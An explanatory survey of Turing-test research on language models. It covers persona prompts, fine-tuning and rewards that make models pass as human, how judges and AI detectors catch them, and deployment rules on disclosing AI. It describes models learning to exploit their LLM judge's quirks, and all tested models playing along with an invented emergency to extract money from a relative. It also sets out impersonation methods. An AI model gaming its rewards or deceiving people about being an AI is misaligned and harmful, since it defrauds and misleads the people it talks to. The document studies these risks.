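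Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's creators, said they chose the character because he could claim to know anything, but his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". His nationality also excused his English. Critics thought the program relied entirely on these excuses, and Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported the complaint that the character masked odd responses. But his age could not excuse all of them. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman that month how many legs a camel has, which any 13-year-old would know, it answered "Something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject.

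PARRY's paranoia and Goostman's age excused the programs' failures, while GPT-4.5's persona mostly hides abilities the model has, so the comparison with Goostman is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.5. But a judge can't tell the difference from a single message, because a model that knows the answer and a program that did not understand the question can both reply "No idea." Longer conversations give better evidence, since evasion should become easier to notice. GPT-5 passed with the same persona in fifteen-minute games, which Goostman would have been very unlikely to do.

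### Who passed, the model or the author of the prompt?

If a model passes only when people write a character for it, perhaps those people deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen thank a colleague, Sydney Taylor, for help writing the persona prompt, and they picked it from five candidates after seeing which did best against visitors to their website. The prompt therefore contains what people had learned about what fools judges.

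In 2025, Jones and Bergen called the question of whether the model or the people who wrote its prompt were responsible "a distinction without a difference". They argued that ELIZA's behaviour also came from instructions people wrote, and that every AI system needs some form of programming. They added that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. The 2026 version keeps both arguments but concedes that the failure without a persona is "nevertheless significant", because it suggests that even very capable models cannot easily infer which behaviour will seem human.

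Turing's rules support those who defend the use of a persona prompt. He asked whether a computer could play well given enough storage and speed and "an appropriate programme", and he assumed that people would write the program. The comparison with ELIZA gives them weaker support. Hardly anyone credits ELIZA for its conversations, because Weizenbaum wrote the rule behind every reply.

The better argument for crediting the model is that a persona prompt supplies so little of the conversation. The people who wrote the prompt described the character in fewer than 200 words and never saw the judges' questions. The model had to work out what this teenager would say about a breakup or a bad lunch. An actor who improvised for five minutes from half a page of notes would get most of the credit. The choice of model also mattered, since LLaMa won fewer games than GPT-4.5 with the same prompt.

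A related complaint is that the prompt is just a set of tricks, such as leaving out apostrophes. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks could save a model from failing for superficial reasons but could not make it win, because in a three-party test it has to seem more human than a real person. But if judges take careless typing as a sign of humanity, a machine that types carelessly can beat a person who types neatly. Judges cited style of language more often than any other kind of reason, in 27% of cases. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This would be easy to test, and would show how much of GPT-4.5's 73% win rate came from the character.

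The people who wrote the prompt worked out that the model should drop its full stops, plead ignorance and stop trying so hard. For some purposes, it doesn't matter who worked this out. Someone who wants to run fake accounts can copy the prompt, and the people who receive the messages are no safer because a human wrote it. But it matters if a pass is supposed to show that a model understands how it comes across to people. GPT-4.5 had the goal, the rules and a list of useful facts, but it did not come up with an effective character by itself. Bergen concedes in the UC San Diego article that the models can appear human-like but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

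### A model that wrote its own prompt

The Finnish study is the best available check on Bergen's concession, because in it the model wrote the character itself. Segersven and Henttonen told GPT-5.2 in three sentences that they were running a Turing test, that the study was about language and culture, and that they wanted a prompt to make a language model credible as the imitator. They used the prompt it wrote in every game, adding only the instruction about length.

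An assistant model wrote GPT-5.2's prompt, which describes a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who is chatting casually and is used to typing quickly on a phone. The aim is to seem like a believable ordinary person rather than to seem intelligent or helpful. The character writes briefly, sometimes hesitates or leaves sentences unfinished, and may forget details, dodge questions, be sarcastic or change its opinion during the conversation. The prompt also lists habits to avoid, including balanced analysis, textbook structure, lists, constant friendly validation and understanding everything too quickly, and these describe fairly well how an assistant model talks.

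GPT-5.2's version is strikingly similar to Jones and Bergen's prompt. Both describe a fairly young, casual, fallible person who writes little and doesn't know everything. GPT-5.2 left out practical details such as a name, a city, recent news and rules for punctuation, but it included a poor memory and some inconsistency, which Jones and Bergen's prompt lacks.

At least one of GPT-5.2's ideas, using colloquial Finnish, seems to have worked very well. In 23 rounds, judges said they had relied on colloquial Finnish, which they always took as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The request had not mentioned casual language, so GPT-5.2 seems to have chosen a style that Finnish judges wrongly believed a machine could not manage.

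This weakens Bergen's concession but doesn't refute it. The Finnish pass rests on only 36 final verdicts. Segersven and Henttonen also ran no games without the role prompt, so nobody knows how much it helped GPT-5.2. The model may not have worked out the answer for itself, either. Jones and Bergen's full prompt had been public since early 2025 and attracted plenty of attention, so the model's training text may well have included it or discussions of it.

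Segersven and Henttonen say that their method reduces the experimenter's contribution without removing it. For example, asking the model for a prompt was their idea. GPT-4.5 without a persona had to start playing at once, while GPT-5.2 first got a chance to describe what a good player would do. Perhaps GPT-4.5 could also have written a decent character, but didn't apply what it knew when its only instruction was to convince the judge. Or GPT-5.2 may be better at predicting what people will find human. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to run the same model with only the instruction to pass, with a prompt it wrote itself, and with a prompt people wrote.

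## Giving a model a personal history and training it to imitate

Developers building a model for the Turing test could do much more than write a persona prompt. They could give it a detailed biography, add a memory to keep its story consistent, let it search a real person's messages, train it on human chat, and reward it for passing as a person. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly with small models. Training on human chat has helped most clearly, and small models trained this way often imitate people better than much larger models that only have a prompt. But nobody appears to have published a frontier model trained to pass the test.

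### A written biography and a memory

The judge in an ordinary Turing test has never met the witness, so the witness's biography can be invented as long as it is plausible and consistent. Jones and Bergen's prompt gave GPT-4.5 only a name, a city and a personality. The model had to make up the rest and keep its later answers consistent with earlier ones, such as whether it had a sister.

Staying in character is easy in a five-minute game, because the model rereads the whole conversation before each reply. Over longer conversations, models tend to drift out of character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested explanation is that the persona instructions lose influence as the conversation gets longer.

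Developers can train models to drift less. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) checked whether each line fitted the assigned persona and earlier lines, and whether the model's answers to questions stayed consistent. They used these checks as rewards, which reduced inconsistency by over 55% in models playing a patient, a student and a chat partner. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) also seems to help. In the simulated civic meetings of *Point of Order* (2025), fine-tuned characters drifted less than prompted ones in 12 of 18 comparisons on a measure of how recognisable each speaker was.

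More biographical detail does not necessarily make a model behave like the person described. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and preferences, then asked the model and the participant the same new questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation between the model's answers and the participants' was 0.20, so one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

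| What the model knew about the person | Average correlation | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.20 | 74.8% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.15 | 74.6% |
| Nothing | 0.08 | 73.4% |

Accuracy here measures how close the answers were on each question's scale, and random answers scored 62.9%. Adding hundreds of extra answers to details such as age, income and religion barely improved accuracy.

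In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), simulations built from people's detailed accounts of themselves agreed with those people more often than with the underlying model, unlike Peng and colleagues' twins. The kind of personal history may therefore matter as much as the amount.

A weak correlation with one person's opinions wouldn't hurt a model much with judges who don't know that person. But Peng and colleagues also found that the digital twins were more rational and better informed than the people they imitated, and varied less from one another. Any judge could notice that a witness knows too much, even if it has a detailed biography.

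### Real messages and people who know the sender

A person's real messages show things a biography leaves out, such as how they joke or complain. One way to use them is to paste a sample into the prompt, as Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) did with several models in *X-TURING*. They asked volunteers to tell the models' conversations from the real person's. Increasing the sample from 10 turns of chat to 100 raised GPT-4's pass rate in ten-turn conversations from 33% to 39%, and a sample of 50 turns was enough for most of that gain. The pass rate fell steeply in much longer conversations.

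With a large archive, developers can use retrieval instead. Software searches the archive for passages related to the current conversation and adds them to the prompt before each reply. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the archive so that it learns to produce the message the person actually sent next.

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in three-minute chats. Each of the 114 participants talked to someone they knew, or to a model imitating that person, and then said which it was. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the messages of each of 12 people. Some versions also had a layered memory, built by a model that summarised conversations into events and events into broader themes. During a chat, the software could start from a theme and look up the details beneath it.

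| Imitator | Taken for the real person |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, sample chat and memory | 5% |
| o1, sample chat and memory | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sample chat and memory | 25% |
| Llama, trained on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Llama, trained on 4,000 examples, with memory | 35% |
| Llama, trained on the full archive, no memory | 42% |
| Llama, trained on the full archive, with memory | 44% |
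| The real person | 71% |

A small model trained on 500 examples did as well as the best of the large prompted models, and it did much better than them when trained on the full archive. The computing cost less than $5. But this was a two-party test, so the best result, 44%, should be compared with the 71% for real people, which is far higher.

The memory contributed much less than the fine-tuning. The difference between 42% and 44% is well within the margin of error. Memory seemed to make answers about personal experiences more convincing but casual banter slightly less so, perhaps because the model sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong. Fine-tuned models also changed the subject abruptly. The prompted models were mostly too enthusiastic, even when they had the right facts.

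How well judges know a person greatly affects how they judge imitations of that person. For *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built five imitators from a small model, using about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Seven acquaintances and five strangers ranked the imitators' replies to 60 prompts alongside the volunteer's own. The strangers had only a basic profile of the volunteer.

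The acquaintances ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers significantly preferred one imitator's replies to the real ones. That imitator was an ordinary assistant model with a memory of the messages and no fine-tuning, and the acquaintances rated this type among the worst. Strangers seem to have rewarded a plausible answer, while acquaintances noticed that the volunteer wouldn't have put it that way. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly reproduced the volunteer's style, while retrieval and memory mainly helped with opinions. Imitators that combined the two approaches did best with acquaintances.

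The study had only one volunteer and 12 evaluators, so these results might not generalise. The evaluators also ranked single replies and could not ask follow-up questions. Still, the contrast suggests that a model built for the standard Turing test doesn't need to imitate anyone accurately. It could take realistic details from a person's archive and badly misrepresent that person without a stranger noticing.

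### The Personal Imitation Game

*Who are you?* studies imitation of a known person in live conversation. In its Personal Imitation Game, a judge spends up to ten minutes in a shared chat room with a "target", whom the judge knows, and an impersonator, who pretends to be that target. The judge then says which player is the real target.

The researchers barred questions that would make the game trivial, such as what the judge gave the target for a birthday. Instead, the players had to plan the rescue of a baby elephant from a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or deal with a bomb in a museum. The game therefore tests manner more than shared memories, although asking about shared memories is the most obvious defence against an impostor in real life.

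Even people who knew each other well found the game hard. In a first study with ten groups of three friends, judges identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not distinguishable from guessing.

The researchers then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. They gave it an archive of 434,085 messages from six platforms, covering 2013 to 2024. He had written about 39% of them. They also gave it his scores on a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software retrieved the 50 most relevant chunks of old messages. A typical prompt contained about 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 25,000 came from the archive. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in 2024, and did not fine-tune it.

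Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part. The system won 7 of its 10 rounds against a friend who was also imitating the author, and lost 13 of 20 against the author himself. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing, and reliably detecting a true rate of 65% would take roughly 85 rounds.

Turing's own criterion compares a machine's success with that of a human impersonator. Friends fooled the judge in 13 of the 30 all-human rounds (43%), and the system did so in 7 of 20 against the author (35%). The difference is much too small to matter with so few rounds, and different people took part in the two studies.

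The judges also had no reason to look for a machine, because the researchers didn't tell them until afterwards that one was playing. When asked whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. In an ordinary Turing test, all 20 would have started with that suspicion. On the other hand, the real author had to answer two chats at once, which may have made him less convincing.

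The system mostly gave itself away by exaggerating the author's style. It overused his emojis, repeated the greeting "Yo bruh" and used one of his phrases too early in the conversation. It also summarised what others had said, gave vague answers, and didn't push back as the author would have when a judge called it incompetent. Once it brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and it ignored the real author's mention of New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party.

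The prompt may have caused some of this, since its instruction to stay on topic would discourage arguments. But the model repeated itself even though the prompt also included an instruction not to repeat messages.

The model's tone also depended on which messages it used. An early version that used only the author's family chats was polite and reserved, while one that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. People write differently to different friends, so a larger archive doesn't necessarily give a model one consistent voice to copy.

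The researchers thought that the autobiography supplied facts people rarely state in chats and that the personality scores helped least. But they didn't test the system with any component removed, so we don't know how much better ten years of messages made it than a good short prompt would have.

### Training on human conversation

A more general approach is to train a model on many people's messages, so that it learns how people write without copying anyone in particular. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict the human side of about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Developers normally train a model on the assistant's side.

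They measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time. Given a short summary of what each person wanted, UserLM-8b scored 7.4 on people's messages from a separate collection. An assistant model of the same size scored 36.3.

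AI-text detection software gave UserLM-8b's opening messages an average 80% likelihood of being human, against 90% for real people's. Assistant models scored between 0% and 3%, even when prompted to be brief and make occasional typos. These scores come from software rather than human judges, and detectors mostly learn to recognise assistant prose, which gives an advantage to a model trained on something else.

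Another of their tests is closer to the Turing test. A model plays a user who asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A person who needed help would not suddenly supply it. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role 39% of the time, the smaller GPT-4o-mini 80%, and UserLM-8b 94%. The more capable of the two GPT-4o models was therefore worse at playing the user in this test.

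Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b from a base model. This worked better than retraining an assistant model, presumably because assistant training had already narrowed the model's style. The result supports a suggestion made by 2024 among people interested in a purpose-built model, who proposed avoiding assistant models altogether. Their simpler method was to give a base model the opening of a transcript labelled as a conversation between two humans and let it continue.

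The same study gives that simpler version little support. Before any further training, the base models predicted human messages worse than the assistant models did, in every comparison. The assistant models may have done better because they were already trained on the chat format. The base models were also small, so a large one with a carefully written transcript might do much better. The advantage the study measured for base models is that they are easier to retrain.

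### Rewarding a model for seeming human

Training on real messages teaches a model to predict what someone wrote. To pass a Turing test, it only has to write one of the many replies a person could plausibly have written. Developers can train it to do this directly with reinforcement learning, by rewarding replies that a judge takes for human. Human judges would be slow and expensive, so researchers use another language model as the judge.

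Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. A much larger model saw a real user's past messages and two possible replies, one by the user and one by the model in training. It gave a score from 1, if the user's reply seemed much more likely to be the real one, to 7, if the model's did. The reward was:

reward = (the score, capped at 5, − 1) / 6

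A score of 4, meaning that the judge saw no difference, earned 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earned 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward there because in early experiments the model learned to seem more human than the human, which suggested that it was exploiting the judge's quirks.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply. The table shows how often people picked the model's reply instead at each stage of training.

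| Training | Chat with an assistant | Reddit comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | 49% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for seeming human | 57% | 50% |

The reward therefore added eight or nine percentage points, a modest gain but enough to bring a small model level with real people on Reddit and somewhat above them in chat. The human judges assessed one reply at a time and could not question the writer. They were also mostly less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Wang and colleagues used as a second judge, so many replies still contained clues that people missed.

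In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) derived their reward from Jones and Bergen's Turing test transcripts. They asked GPT-5 to pick the human in each pair of conversations and explain why, then condensed its reasons into a list of 16 traits. The reward was a weighted sum of a witness's ratings on these traits. Short, casual replies counted most in a witness's favour, followed by small typos. Slang and emojis counted slightly against the witness, perhaps because the persona-prompted models used them too much.

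They used this score to train a 14-billion-parameter assistant model, then had 69 people chat with pairs of models playing medical patients and say which seemed more human. The trained model won 62% of its comparisons and the untrained one 54%. None of the patients was a real person, so these are not Turing test win rates, and with a little over 200 comparisons per model, the eight-point gap could be partly due to chance. Training also made the model's behaviour more uniform on several traits, which could give it away in a longer test.

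A bad judge can ruin this kind of training. In *Echo-N1* (2025), researchers used an existing language model to judge whether text sounded human. The reward kept rising while the model being trained produced increasingly strange text that only the judge rated as human. The researchers concluded they needed to train a judge for the purpose. For the Turing test, the safest check is to keep bringing in new human judges, but automated rewards are supposed to avoid that expense.

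What a model learns from such training depends on whom it imitates. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), researchers rewarded a small model when a stronger model misclassified the small model's answers as its own. They never gave the small model the correct answers, but its accuracy on separate test questions improved by 5 to 13 percentage points in mathematics, programming, database queries and common-sense reasoning. The stronger model was more likely to misclassify correct answers. Training a model to pass for a 19-year-old who doesn't know much about the world would not reward correct answers in this way.

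### Why no lab has published such a model

In 2024, people suggested that academics work with AI labs to optimise a model for the Turing test without releasing it. Such a project would show how well models could pass as human, which prompting alone could not settle. The answer matters for deciding how to deploy them. Another suggestion was to let language models rate the replies once they could read well enough to replace human raters. Wang and colleagues and Hasan and colleagues have since done this on a small scale.

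Sceptics replied that the labs couldn't build such a model and wouldn't want to. They thought humans had too many odd habits to reproduce, and that a judge who made a little effort would catch any model then available, especially one that relied on a prompt. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate shows that they were too pessimistic about short games with ordinary judges. It doesn't refute the stronger version of their objection, which is about experts with hours to ask questions.

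The commercial objection was that a lab would spend a great deal on something that it couldn't sell and that might embarrass it. This looks weaker now, because labs can use models that behave like people to test their assistants. GPT-4o solved 57% of a set of coding and mathematics tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 75% when another copy of GPT-4o did. Developers who test assistants only with polite, orderly simulated users will overestimate the assistants. Tavus, the company behind the video test, has also treated a claimed pass as good publicity.

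Impersonation is a more serious worry. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a particular person is well suited to fraud. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, every model tested eventually played along with a scenario in which it invented an emergency to get money from a relative. Both Naous and colleagues and Hasan and colleagues have nevertheless released their trained models publicly. These models are small, but anyone with enough computing power could use the same methods to train a large open model.

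Lab policies and disclosure laws also discourage a commercial version. Under Anthropic's published guidance, its Claude models should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. California prohibits using bots that conceal what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

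None of these rules would prevent a controlled experiment. Judges in a Turing test know that one witness may be a machine and have agreed to be deceived, and the AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A lab could train such a model, test it and keep it private, and some may have done so. The published evidence comes from large models prompted to imitate people and small models trained to do so, so we still don't know how well a large model would do with both prompting and training.

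## How judges recognise a model in conversation

Judges make small talk in most Turing test games and often decide based on how the witness writes, which can mislead them when a model has a good persona prompt. Judges have been more accurate when they noticed what a witness didn't know or how it handled a question, and most accurate in the few games where they typed something strange. The best detection software is now more accurate than people, even on transcripts of five-minute chats that fooled the judges who took part.

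### What judges ask

Jones and Bergen classified the strategies judges used in their five-minute games, and a game could count under more than one strategy. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking what the witness had done that day or did for a living. In 50% they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. In 13% they checked whether the witness knew about its situation, such as the weather or the look of the game screen. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning, although Turing's sample dialogue consists mostly of such questions.

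Judges were most accurate when they sent random letters or nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions. A person who gets a message like that will probably be puzzled or make a joke, while a model trained to be helpful may try to do something useful with it. But few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Because the judges chose their own questions, Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the tactic or the judges' skill explains the accuracy. Assigning the tactic to judges at random would separate the two explanations and show whether people can learn it.

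Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce a plausible answer.

Online workers asked more about emotions and more often invited the witness to say something taboo, while students asked more logic and maths questions. The choice of questions explains at most part of the students' greater accuracy, because they were more accurate than the online workers with all but one of the strategies.

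### What judges go by

Judges cited style of language most often, followed by the flow of the conversation, which came up in 23% of cases. One complained that a witness "kept avoiding questions". Many others could offer only a gut feeling. Judges were most accurate when they cited a witness's ignorance or how it dealt with questions, such as always asking one back.

Segersven and Henttonen analysed their Finnish test in a similar way. They classified what the judge had relied on in each of the 178 rounds and calculated the identification ratio, which is 0 when right and wrong verdicts are equal in number. The last column below converts the ratio into a share of correct verdicts by counting half of the undecided verdicts as correct.

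| What the judge relied on | Share of rounds | Identification ratio | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What language models can and can't do | 13% | 0.29 | 65% |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 41% | 0.14 | 57% |
| Contact with the physical world | 8% | 0.00 | 50% |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 | 44% |
| Style of language | 33% | −0.35 | 33% |

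Judges who relied on style did worse than chance, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human. In one example Segersven and Henttonen give of this mistake, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The first said not to worry so much about what others think, and to keep doing the things you like even if they're a bit embarrassing. The second recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge wrongly picked the first as human, citing a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. The content was arguably a better clue, since almost anyone could have given the first answer and the second was oddly specific.

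The judges had some reason to rely on style. In earlier imitation games between people, style was consistently the best way to catch outsiders, who would get the local way of talking slightly wrong. Language models are unusually good at imitating how people talk, so judging by style failed against GPT-5.2.

The evidence that the two best strategies help is weaker than it looks in the table. For technical probing of what models can do, Segersven and Henttonen report only a trend (p = 0.059). Their result for signs of a self is significant, but it comes from comparing those rounds with all the others, including the style rounds that lowered the average. Neither strategy is clearly better than guessing. If the rounds were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about −0.1 to 0.3 for signs of a self and −0.1 to 0.7 for technical probing. The two researchers also initially disagreed on how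 to classify 39% of the rounds.

Jones and Bergen found questions about human experience nearly useless. The apparent conflict with the Finnish result may come from how the games were classified. Jones and Bergen went by what the judge asked, while Segersven and Henttonen went by what the judge relied on in the answer. A judge can ask about childhood and still base the verdict on the commas in the reply. Finnish judges who looked for a self at least once were less confident in their final verdicts, so they seem to have trusted this method less, even though it worked better for them than judging by style.

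### Tells of style

Style is the easiest tell for a developer to change, followed by what the model appears to know. Differences from humans in ability or experience are harder to hide.

The group chats in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* show how much models' style can differ from people's when the prompt doesn't correct for it well. People wrote 5.3 words per message on average, and the models wrote more than three times as many. The models also sent about 3.5 times as many messages each and made about half as many spelling mistakes. Of the four models, human judges were least accurate against Qwen2.5-14B, which made nearly as many spelling mistakes as people did. This may be a coincidence, since only 17 people took part.

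Some of these tells disappear without anyone trying to remove them. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typing errors. Human judges relied heavily on length and correctly took the longer answer to be the machine's. With GPT-5, the difference in length had mostly gone. Punctuation and typing errors were then better clues, but people used them only weakly.

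A few lines in a persona prompt can change the length, punctuation and slang of a model's messages. Training on real chats should make the messages more natural, because a model told to drop its apostrophes may drop all of them, whereas people are inconsistent. A purpose-built model would also need updating as judges learn what models can do. For example, once Finns know that models can write colloquial Finnish, writing it will no longer help a model pass.

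### Tells of knowledge

Judges can recognise a model because it may know too much in general or too little about their own surroundings, such as a university campus. Judges used the first of these clues when they reached accurate verdicts based on a participant's ignorance.

A developer could train a model on real people's answers to quizzes and exams, including wrong answers and blanks, to teach it what its character wouldn't know. The gaps in the character's knowledge also have to be consistent, because a witness who can't name Australia's capital but can explain how its senators are elected looks stranger than one who knows both.

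To show local knowledge, a model mostly needs the right information. With web search, it could look up a campus café while the judge waited for it to finish typing. It could not look up things that nobody has written down, such as which lecturer is always late, though it could claim not to have taken that course. Such an excuse might work once or twice in five minutes, but if the judge kept asking, the model would soon seem to know nobody and go nowhere.

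### Tells of experience and ability

Segersven and Arminen published a Turing test among rock climbers in 2025. According to Segersven and Henttonen's summary, the model was fluent in climbing slang and had its facts right, but it could not talk convincingly about physical experiences such as fear, or about the discipline of training. A persona prompt doesn't easily fix this weakness.

This also seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding about human experience. Climbers probably differ because they know what fear on a rock face is like and how other climbers talk about it, so a stock answer sounds wrong to them. A judge who asks a stranger about being in love has much less to compare the answer with. The acquaintances in Guo and colleagues' study had a similar advantage, and they detected imitations that strangers preferred to the real person.

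The climbing result doesn't show that a model needs a body to pass. Climbers write a lot about fear and training, so a model trained on their conversations might do much better than one with only a prompt. In the Finnish test, judges looked for signs of contact with the physical world in only 14 rounds, and in those rounds they did no better than chance. A purpose-built model could borrow real people's accounts of their experiences, but it would have more trouble with follow-up questions about details those accounts left out, because it would have to invent an answer that someone with the experience would believe.

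Some apparent differences in ability between models and people are habits from assistant training. A model obeys an instruction from the judge, or earnestly interprets a string of random letters, because its developers rewarded it for being helpful. Further training on how people react to such messages could probably remove the habit. Judges could rely for longer on abilities that a model lacks altogether, but finding these gaps takes more time and skill than most of these judges had.

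### Whether familiarity with AI helps

Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted a judge's accuracy, and the fifteen-minute games gave the same result. Students who thought they had done well generally had, but this was not true of the online workers.

These judges never found out during the experiment whether their verdicts were right, so they had little chance to improve. They also rated their own knowledge, and a self-rating is a rough measure of skill. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for recipes has read a lot of chatbot writing but may never have tried to tell it from a person's.

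Zhao and colleagues found a small exception. Frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer when asked to find the machine's. They had no advantage when asked to find the human's answer, or against GPT-4 in either task.

Longer texts provide much stronger evidence that some people are good at recognising a model. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. The five had no special training, and they did better than most detection software, even when the researchers had paraphrased the text to disguise it. They looked for words that models overuse, as well as formality and a lack of originality.

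It isn't clear how much of this skill would carry over to a Turing test. An article gives a reader hundreds of words to study and reread, while GPT-4.5 with its persona showed a judge perhaps twenty. A model pretending to be a bored 19-year-old doesn't need to be original, and the vocabulary that gives away an AI-written article seldom comes up in casual chat. Pooling five opinions also helps, but a Turing test usually has one judge. However, a skilled reader acting as judge could ask both witnesses to write a long paragraph, though a model could refuse.

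### Reading a conversation and taking part in it

A judge in a Turing test can follow up a suspicious answer, but someone who reads the transcript afterwards is limited to the questions the judge asked. In a 2024 experiment, human and AI judges (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) who read transcripts were less accurate than the original questioners, and their overall accuracy was below chance. Both groups judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did the real people.

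A later experiment found no significant difference between live judges and readers, despite what looked like good evidence that asking one's own questions helps. Perhaps most live judges don't use that opportunity. Someone who spends four messages on small talk learns little more than a person who reads it later.

A large study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026 compared reading conversations with taking part in them, using different models. *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that people who read conversations correctly recognised 66% of the human replies but 47% of the machine replies. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right just over 56% of the time. The researchers then let judges question a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a phone app, and the judges were right in all ten conversations.

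The live judges asked about family, emotions and personal experience. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes gave itself away by refusing to answer, and its typing speed and message length also helped the judges. When the researchers switched to Llama 3 70B with its safety restrictions turned off, judges no longer got every conversation right. The earlier ten correct verdicts out of ten therefore seem to be due largely to GPT-3.5 Turbo's assistant habits. That score is also compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 69%.

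### Seven chatbots as judges

In October 2026, several news outlets reported that chatbots were very bad at recognising one another. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that they identified three AI participants in 98 tests. The study, from Paris Cité University, was published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, and the preprint *When machines judge humanness* describes the same experiment with the same seven models. The models included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so the news coverage was about models well behind the newest ones.

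Each model acting as judge asked one unknown partner at a time up to ten questions, then said whether the partner was human and how likely that was. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) reports three correct identifications in 238 tests, but this total seems to include the tests with human partners. Seven judges facing seven models under two prompts makes 98 tests, and the same judges facing the study's 20 human participants makes another 140, for a total of 238. If so, the rate for models is three in 98, or about 3%.

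All three of the judges' successes (three out of 49, or 6%) came when the AI participant had a minimal prompt, with instructions only to hide its identity and communicate like a human. The judges caught none when it had a fuller prompt, with instructions to keep a consistent personality, give short answers and make occasional small mistakes.

A judge who answered "human" every time would have scored zero out of 98, so much of this failure could come from a strong tendency to say "human". But on average, the judges also gave AI participants a higher chance of being human (88%) than real people (78%). A tendency to say "human" would raise both figures but would not explain why the AI figure was higher. The real people were all members of the research group, and other people might have seemed more human to the judges.

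The chatbots chose questions much like those human judges choose. According to Müller, 14% were about feelings, 13% about memories and 11% about behaviour. The chatbots mostly justified their verdicts by citing an authentic personality or believable emotions, which language models can easily imitate in text. In the few cases where they recognised an AI, the main clue was the regular, structured form of its answers.

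### Newer AI judges

More recent models are much better judges, at least when they can compare two witnesses. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave models 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which witness was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%. The people who had judged the same games live were right 55% of the time. GPT-4 scored 48% and GPT-3.5 40%, so the poor results of 2024 were largely due to the models available then.

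The persona prompt still worked on the newer judges, as this comparison shows.

| Judge | Correct, witness without a persona | Correct, witness with a persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the live games | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

The AI judges were almost never fooled by a model without a persona. When the model had a persona, they did only somewhat better than guessing, though still much better than the human judges. Hager and colleagues caution that the AI judges are newer than the witnesses and may have seen text by those witnesses in training. A test of GPT-5.5 against a witness of its own generation might give a different result. The AI judges also benefited from questions that people had asked to expose a machine.

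Longer transcripts did not make the task steadily easier for human or model judges. Extra messages give a judge more evidence, but they also give the model more time to establish its persona. There were too few very long games to tell which effect matters more.

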